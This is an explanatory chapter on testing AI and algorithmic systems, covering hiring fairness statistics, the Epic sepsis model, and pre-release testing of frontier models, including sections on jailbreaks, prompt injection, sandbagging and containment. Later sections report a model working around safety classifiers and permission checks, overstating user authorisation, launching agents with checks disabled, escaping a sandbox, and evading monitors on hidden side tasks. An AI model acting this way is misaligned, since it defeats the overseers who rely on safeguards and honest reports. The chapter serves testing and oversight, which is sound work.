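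### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Testers can calculate selection rates, the share of each group that the process selects, without knowing the right answers, which they would need to calculate error rates. This is one reason selection rates are so common in hiring. New York City's audit law uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

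Here are two tests of the same ranker, one with ten times as many people:

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 12 of 40 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Women selected | 11 of 50 (22%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| z | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.36 to 1.48 | 0.59 to 0.92 |

The z statistic measures the gap between the two selection rates against the gap that chance alone tends to produce:

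z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates for men and women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in each group, and p is the overall selection rate. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

In the smaller test, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the ranker had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The larger test is good evidence of a real gap, but the size of the gap is still uncertain because the interval includes ratios above 0.80. The earlier example, in which 38 of 1,000 women and 62 of 1,000 men reached the top 100, has a z of about 2.5, so chance is also an unlikely explanation for that gap.

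A tester can work out the sample size beforehand. The test needs about 850 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30 and 24 per cent, a ratio of 0.80. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job. They can pool several similar vacancies, or ask the developer for results from other customers, though these may not apply to their own applicants.

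#### Where the threshold comes from

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers. The ratio of 0.73 from 90 applicants is therefore a reason to collect more data rather than a finding of discrimination. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how to assess adverse impact from AI selection tools.

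The guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional. It objected mainly that employers could be liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and would make decisions by race to protect themselves. In its view, an employer needs to show only that a selection method rationally serves a valid business purpose, while someone who sues must prove that the method caused the unequal effects and that an equally effective alternative would reduce them.

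The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, which is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, and it does not abolish private or state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The EEOC has been preparing to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review.

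This leaves employers with conflicting legal risks when they choose between models. The Blueprint advises trying several and picking the one with the least adverse impact. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its example is the New Haven fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed others, and lost in the Supreme Court. Yet an employer that never looks for a model with less disparate impact risks a private lawsuit, because employers are still liable under Title VII if they refuse an equally effective alternative of that kind. An employer that records how well each model predicts job performance will at least have evidence for either dispute.

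### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose the fraud detector has a false negative rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent for both groups of claimants, A and B. If fraud is twice as common in group A, a flagged claim from that group is more likely to be fraudulent than one from group B, even though the error rates are the same. The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is the detector's positive predictive value.

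| Per 1,000 claims | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% | 67% |

With equal error rates, more than half of the people flagged in group B are honest, compared with a third in group A. The agency could use a stricter standard for flagging people in group B until a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The last column assumes the detector could do this without missing more fraud. Honest people in group A would then be more than twice as likely as honest people in group B to have their payments suspended.

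No amount of engineering removes the conflict, because it is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation between the quantities, where *b* is the base rate, the share of the group's claims that are fraudulent:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. The main exception is a detector that never flags an honest claim.

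A tester therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. If a flag suspends someone's payment at once, the false positive rate deserves priority, because mistakes stop payments to honest claimants. If a flag only sends the file to an investigator, equal predictive value is a better choice, since an investigator who knows that flags for one group are usually wrong may start to ignore them. In hiring, the false negative rate matters because a false negative denies a suitable person a job. Selection rates are also useful in hiring when nobody can say reliably who was suitable.

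The tester should also question the base rates. Group A may have twice as much recorded fraud because investigators checked its members twice as often. If so, all the figures in the table are unreliable.

Legislators sometimes require a tool to be unbiased without specifying how to measure bias. A 2019 Idaho law, which the Blueprint holds up as an example, requires any pretrial risk assessment to be "shown to be free of bias" against legally protected groups before use. Courts use these assessments to help decide whom to release before trial. A tool could pass a test based on predictive value and fail one based on false positives, so a vendor and a defence lawyer could each cite a respectable measure to support opposite conclusions.

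### Testing the people and the system together

All these figures measure the system's output, but not how recruiters use it. Recruiters may trust a high score and skim the application. For this reason, Oesterling and colleagues recommend including user studies in internal testing. They also recommend testing unusual cases that might break the system.

A simple design uses applications that an expert panel has already judged. Half the recruiters work with the ranking and half without it, and the tester compares both sets of shortlists with the panel's verdicts. If the recruiters with the ranking choose no better than the others, the ranking has not helped them, however accurate it is when tested alone. The tester should calculate selection rates for the final shortlists as well as for the ranking, since recruiters can widen or narrow a gap between applicant groups when they depart from the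 ranking.

The tester can also plant errors to see whether recruiters catch them, for example by giving low scores to 20 strong applications and high scores to 20 weak ones. If the recruiters correct 35 of the 40, their review is a real safeguard, but if they correct only four, the system is in effect making the decisions. Agencies could use this test to check the Office of Personnel Management's argument that an official's independent review keeps a hiring tool from being high-impact. The planted applications should be copies of real ones or invented, so that no real applicant loses a job because of the test.

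Agreement between the reviewer and the system is weak evidence that either is right. A recruiter who has seen a score of 95 is likely to find reasons for it. The Blueprint says later monitoring should check the actual accuracy of predictions, not just a human operator's opinion of it.

### A limited trial

A cautious trial starts by having the system score real cases as they arrive, without showing the scores to anyone who makes decisions. The tester later compares the scores with what happened. This reveals problems that tests on archived cases miss, such as a field that staff fill in only after the decision.

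Live use can then begin in a few offices or for a random share of vacancies, while the old process continues elsewhere for comparison. During the trial, recruiters should read some applications the ranker rejected. If they read a random 50 of the 1,900 and find two suitable people, the ranker has probably missed dozens (the simple estimate is 76). The employer needs a way to reconsider those applicants, and the authority to end the trial early if it crosses a limit in the plan.

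Federal agencies can pilot a decision system before testing it, because M-25-21's exemption for pilots covers pre-deployment testing. A pilot of an untested fraud detector could therefore suspend real payments. The memorandum requires testing in a pilot only where practicable, and sets no limit on a pilot's size or length. OMB's description of a pilot, a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity", is circular. The inventory's question about testing applies only to fully deployed systems, so an agency could put off answering it for a long time by extending a pilot.

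### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a vendor's results failing to carry over to other settings comes from medicine. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, developed a model to warn staff when a patient might be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

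*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

Wong and colleagues measured the model's area under the curve, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

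At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays and caught 843 cases of sepsis. It missed the other 1,709, a false negative rate of 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had about seven false alarms for each case it caught. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases the model caught.

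Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. The objection is fair for the alerts, because a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms. But a different threshold could not have raised the area under the curve from 0.63 to 0.76, because that measure covers every possible threshold, so a hospital would have had to change the model itself.

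Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures describe the old model, so a hospital considering the current one needs to run its own test.

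A later study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), showed why those orders matter. The model did well when the study counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but fell to roughly the level of chance when the study counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the time, the model was detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Testers can avoid this mistake by giving the system only the information that would be available when its prediction could still change what someone does.

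Both studies tested predictions against outcomes. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also examined how organisations had designed and built their systems. They interviewed the people involved and compared the work with a written set of good practices. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They also found that most existing methods for evaluating AI have little evidence of being usable or effective. Their own evidence comes from only two systems and six expert interviews, and they did not try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes. An agency could follow good practice throughout and still have a housing tool that ranks the wrong families first, so it would need to test the tool's predictions as well.

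## Testing a frontier model before it is released

Testers of a housing tool or an applicant ranker start from its purpose, but a frontier model has no single purpose. People will ask it to write code, explain a lease and plan a holiday, and a few will ask for help with a weapon. Nobody can draw a representative sample of all those uses, and an average over them would hide the rare ones that could kill people. Testers of frontier models therefore start from possible harms. They pick a few dangerous abilities, measure how far the model has them, and check whether its safeguards stop people from misusing them.

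This changes what a good score means. A ranker that finds more suitable applicants is closer to ready for use, but a model that does well on a virology test needs stronger safeguards. The worst mistake in testing such a model is failing to bring out an ability, because the tester may then clear a dangerous model for release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the whole process of testing a model before release. A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests, abilities and safeguards at release. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted people and organisations. The company published the card on 1 September 2026. It ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside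 evaluators for some.

### Dangerous abilities and thresholds

A developer first names the abilities that worry it and decides how much of each would be too much. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results.
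- **CB-2:** the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

A model crosses a third threshold, for automated AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. As evidence of such a speedup, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

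All three thresholds describe consequences in the world, which no test measures directly. Testers use substitutes, such as a set of virology problems, and decide what score on each would be notable. The developer then has to interpret a high score. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was no longer hard enough to distinguish strong models from one another and because the targets were simulated people. The objection about simulated people would apply equally to a reassuring score. A developer can avoid suspicion by stating beforehand which results it would disregard, much as an employer should set the acceptable impact ratio before measuring it.

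Tests also become too easy as models improve. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience working with the model and on internal measures of the pace of its research. Anthropic removed many of those measures from the public version of its risk report, so outside readers cannot check them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did its own testing and reached findings consistent with the company's.

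### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model that refuses dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous capabilities even if it has them. To tell whether a model is unable or just unwilling, developers make a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its red-teaming and for several of the automated scores. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

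The model also needs good tools and enough time. In one test, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, and the model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The company had already given the task to 57 skilled people and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of computer time, a million tokens and eight attempts. On average it beat three quarters of the people at design and more than nine tenths at prediction. One attempt beat the best person at prediction.

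In a second version of the test, Mythos 5.1 could read eight reports of an older model's attempts and had 24 hours and two million tokens. It improved on every measure, so its first scores were clearly not its limit. Because the testers changed the time, the tokens and the reading material together, nobody can tell which changes helped.

An average over attempts can understate the danger as well. If one attempt in eight beats the best human, someone who makes 20 attempts has a good chance of at least one such result:

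1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

One in eight is a rough estimate because it comes from so few attempts. The person would also need to recognise the best attempt, which in biology usually takes laboratory work.

#### The tester's skill

A model's score depends partly on who is operating it. Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to red-team Mythos 5.1, and they found they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic concedes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers who have long used such models. An unskilled tester could therefore judge a capable model to be harmless.

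The best remedy is to match the testers to the threshold. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, so novices should take the test. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, so it needs the best specialists and operators available. Anthropic's red team included both experts and non-experts. Readers of a result should check the testers' qualifications, hours and tools, because a model's failure at a task may only reflect the testers' limited skill, time or equipment.

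### The biology results

The automated tests gave these results for Mythos 5.1:

| Test | Result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' screening | met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | all 10 pathogens |
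| RNA prediction and design | above the 75th percentile of people | 75th percentile of people |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | better than a specialised model | better than a specialised model |

The model reached the notable level on every test except DNA screening. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a passing score means the DNA would work. The grading can reject valid designs and accept designs that would not produce a working virus.

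Small differences between models' scores on such tests mean little. On the virology questions, Anthropic's earlier Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and its Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. The order was reversed on an older implementation of the same test, where Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

Specialists then used the model in longer exercises to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The chemistry ratings are weak evidence either way because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely. No expert in these exercises has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

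Another exercise used a defensive problem to test whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so this opinion is the only evidence that the model was necessary.

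#### Why Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2

The automated scores alone could support a finding that the model had crossed the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic regards those tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because of weaknesses that the red-teamers reported. The model rarely had original ideas, went along with weak questions, presented overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported the findings of scientific papers, and wrote impractical laboratory protocols.

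But Anthropic also suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version, which the red-teamers used. The main evidence against danger therefore came from a version that may be less capable than the released one. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 itself and concluded that the problem only modestly reduced its confidence.

Judging each model against its predecessor is also risky, because a series of modest gains, each too small to change the verdict, could eventually take a model past the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic called its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It then described Mythos 5.1 as modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and placed it below the threshold too. Anthropic restricts access to advanced biology in both models anyway, so less depends on the verdict.

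### Testing the safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or defeating every protection. The public gets the model with its safeguards, so testers have to test that version separately. Since Fable and Mythos share the same weights, Fable's extra protection must lie outside the model. It includes classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

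A classifier set to miss fewer dangerous requests will usually block more harmless ones. For Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate security work. They block less of this work than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than Opus 5's do.

Testers then look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the safeguards don't block it. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The value of such a finding depends on how many people searched, for how long, and what they stood to gain. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). Real attackers also learn from each failure and share what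 works, so their chance of success is higher than this calculation implies.

In another attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user. Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark.

A model's behavior also depends on the product around it. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It did better on Anthropic's own website because the company adds standing safety instructions there. A business that builds its own product on a model may write different instructions, so it should test that product rather than rely on the developer's figures.

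### The written result and the release decision

The write-up should connect each threshold to the tests, the model version tested, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but admits it cannot be fully confident. It describes the remaining catastrophic risk from known types of weapon as low "but still not negligible", given the classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

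Anthropic makes the decision with input from outside evaluators, so the company that will earn money from the model also sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and weighs the results. Publication lets readers find gaps like the one in the red-teaming. Governments have a stronger check because they can test a model before it is released to the public.

### Government testing in the United States

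The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

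On 5 May 2026, the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its staff evaluate models before and after release. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, for the same reason that Anthropic makes a helpful-only version. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified facilities.

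The agreements are about national security, and NIST did not mention bias or discrimination when it announced them. If an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, a CAISI evaluation will not show whether the model marks down women. Anthropic tests for bias in its own standard evaluations, but a general test cannot predict the impact ratio for a particular employer's vacancies, so the employer still has to measure it.

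The announcement gives the centre no power to stop a release and describes the results as leading to "voluntary product improvements". It includes no findings from the 40 evaluations, though the centre does publish some of its work, such as an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek mentioned in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

### The executive order of June 2026

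On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route for government testing. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. This definition does not use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in state law.

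Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days is still within the framework. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

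The order is even narrower than the CAISI agreements. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order does not address AI governance beyond cybersecurity. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping with biological weapons might not meet the order's threshold.

Officials finalized the tests around the deadline. When they announced this on 3 August, they did not immediately explain which metrics they would use or how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

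Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because publishing a hacking benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models on the questions. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. Liu proposes using government-funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. This would protect the benchmark and still let someone else check the NSA's work, though it would take some extra time.

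#### Is the testing voluntary?

The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for the administration's approval before releasing it broadly in July.

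The order's text supports Cooley's view that participation is optional. But a developer deciding whether to hand over its next model will also consider what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress explains that choice better than Cooley does.

The government may also lack the expertise to test models well. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in June that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed, according to the business news site PYMNTS. CAISI's 40 evaluations show that the first claim is exaggerated. His point about hiring is more serious, because unskilled testers tend to underestimate what a model can do.

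### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release and depends on developers' cooperation. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they announced it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so its testing leaves much the same gap as CAISI's.

Anthropic reported that the institute had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks where the model must move from one machine to another. Ranges test whether a model can link many steps into a complete attack, which separate puzzles do not. Across all its cyber tests, Anthropic found Opus 5 better than an earlier model at finding weaknesses in software, but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The distinction between finding and exploiting weaknesses matters for safeguards, because defenders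 need to find them as much as attackers do.

The British institute also publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which lets outsiders use the same tools and examine how they work. The benchmarks under the American order are classified, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

### Short testing periods

A 16-hour exercise poorly represents a weapons project that might last months. Thirty days would be plenty for automated hacking tests, but hardly enough to recruit specialists and novices, train them to use the model, run a controlled trial and grade the results. Anthropic warns that time-limited tests may miss the danger from general improvements that make research more productive.

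Testers can gain time by starting before the model is finished. Anthropic tests several versions during training, then judges the release candidate, taking the trend into account. CAISI's agreements also allow it to assess models before and after release. Early tests help with planning and spotting trends, but they cannot detect an ability that appears only in the last stage of training. It is safer to treat the results of a short test as a lower limit on the model's abilities and put safeguards in place before results reach the danger threshold, as Anthropic did with biology.

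### Models that recognise a test

Many test problems look artificial, so a model may recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the results misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

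Testers can make test problems more realistic, examine the model's internals where they have access, and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during internal use and found no sandbagging or long-term deception. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean monitoring record is less convincing for a model that is good at avoiding monitors, and no test yet removes this doubt.

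### Changes after the test and use before release

Developers keep changing a model after testing it. Anthropic ran its biology red-teaming on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, which it considered representative of the final one. Ten weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers also change safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 did not, and a developer can make a change like that without changing the weights.

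A test report should identify the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its classifiers. It should also state which changes would require a new test, including more training, new tools and looser safeguards. A full repeat may be unnecessary after a small change, but testers should at least rerun the tests whose results were closest to a threshold.

Testing before public release also comes too late for some risks, because the developer's own staff are already using the model. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5.1 extensively before release. Monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other AI agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks and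 had no goal of its own. The 30 days in the June order precede release to outside partners, so they don't cover earlier use by staff. A developer that wants to cover that use needs a separate review before staff get access.

One advantage of internal use as a source of evidence is its scale. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test with 1,000 cases, but should appear about 100 times in a million monitored completions.

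### Keeping tests isolated

In 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached real systems outside the test environment. Rozen reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed breaches of other companies' systems by their AI tools. In a smaller incident, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. The wider disclosures made Anthropic less certain about its models' behaviour, and it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

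A hacking test is unusually risky because the tester asks the model to break into something, often after removing the safeguards that might have made it refuse. The sandbox may then be the only remaining barrier. Telling the model to stay inside is not enough. Anyone running such a test should at least:

- block outside connections in the network itself, and have someone who did not build the sandbox try to get out before the test begins
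- use invented targets and passwords, with no names or addresses that belong to real organisations
- watch the model's actions as they happen, with someone on duty who can stop the test
- decide beforehand who will warn an outside organisation if the model reaches it.

Strict isolation makes a test less realistic. A model that cannot reach the internet may fail at a task it could otherwise complete, or infer from the missing connection that it is being tested. Testers can reduce the problem by building imitation websites and software repositories inside the sandbox. The owners of outside systems have not agreed to take part, so testers should leave out any task that still needs the real internet and report the gap.

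## Writing an algorithmic impact assessment

Tests show how often a system is wrong. An impact assessment also records who is harmed by the mistakes, what the deployer will do about them, and who accepted the remaining risk. The deployer normally writes it, because the same software can do much more harm in one office than in another.

Algorithmic impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before they go ahead, but does not require them to choose the least harmful option. Governments later applied the method to personal data, in the United States through the E-Government Act of 2002 and in Europe through data protection law. Most AI assessments have the same limit as environmental ones, since a deployer can accurately describe a serious harm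 and still proceed. Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 sets a stricter rule, requiring federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate the risks, but each agency decides for itself whether it has done so.

### The order of work

Suppose an agency wants the fraud detector that flags 600 of every 10,000 benefits claims. It should begin the assessment before it signs a contract, because signing rules out most of the alternatives. It first states the purpose as a decision that somebody will make, such as which claims to investigate. It then lists the alternatives, which should include doing nothing and might include hiring more investigators, random checks or a clearer claim form, and explains why it prefers the detector.

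The next step is to identify the people affected, meaning everyone whose claim the system scores and anyone who lives on the payment. Consultation should start at this stage, although templates tend to put it near the end. Claimants' advisers may know that a short suspension means a missed rent payment, and the agency needs to hear that while it can still change the design. The assessment should record who objected to what and what the agency changed as a result.

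The agency then describes where the data come from, which years they cover and who is missing from them. It also reports the test results, with sample sizes and the version of the system tested.

The harms section describes how the system's errors affect people. In the test, the detector flagged 470 honest claims and the caseworkers flagged 500. The detector would still do more harm, because its flag suspends payment, while a caseworker's flag only opened an investigation. If a suspension lasts three weeks on average, honest claimants will go without money for a total of 9,870 days per 10,000 claims.

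Each harm needs a measure to reduce it, a person responsible and a date. The agency might decide that a caseworker must check every flagged claim before payment stops. Suppose the caseworkers in a trial clear 400 of the 470 honest claims, but also 20 of the 130 fraudulent ones. The agency would then suspend 70 honest claimants and catch 110 fraudulent claims, still more than the 100 it caught before. The final assessment should include these figures, because the earlier ones describe a process the agency no longer plans to use.

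The section on appeals should specify who hears them, whether payment continues during the appeal, and how long a decision takes, because a decision after four months comes too late to remedy a three-week suspension.

Whoever signs the assessment should have the authority to refuse, and should read the reviewer's objections first. The assessment ends with the date of its next revision and a list of events that would bring that date forward. Vought's definition of a "significant modification" in M-25-21 works well as a trigger. It covers any change that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading, including a change of context or purpose. Extending the detector from housing benefit to disability benefit would count, even if the vendor had not changed the software.

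### Three official templates

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes Canada's version, as of May 2026, as a scored online questionnaire for federal departments. M-25-21 lists seven headings for US agencies to write under. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out six elements for the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. None of the three matches the full sequence of steps above.

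| | Canada | M-25-21 | EU Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The department that runs the system | The agency that uses the AI | Certain deployers, mostly public bodies |
| Purpose and alternatives | Reasons for automating, performance targets | Expected benefit compared with the existing process; effects of not using AI | The process in which the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long |
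| People affected | Clients, including disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities | The public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Categories of people and groups |
| Data | 16 scored questions | Summary of the data and its fitness for the purpose | No field |
| Test results | Performance for people with different identity factors | Metrics or analysis behind the expected benefit | No field |
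| Harms | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment; how lasting they are | Potential impacts, including unlawful discrimination | Specific risks to each group |
| Mitigation | 37 scored questions | Planned measures | What the deployer will do if a risk materialises |
| Review and appeal by a person | Recourse process | Separate duty | Human oversight and complaints |
| Consultation | Who, when, and what concerns they raised | Separate duty, "where appropriate" | No field |
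| Costs | No separate area | Direct costs and savings | No field |
| Who reviews it | An expert chosen by the department, from level II | An agency employee who did not work on the system | Nobody before use; a national authority receives the results |
| Sign-off | Senior approval from level III | Signature of the person accepting the risk | No field |
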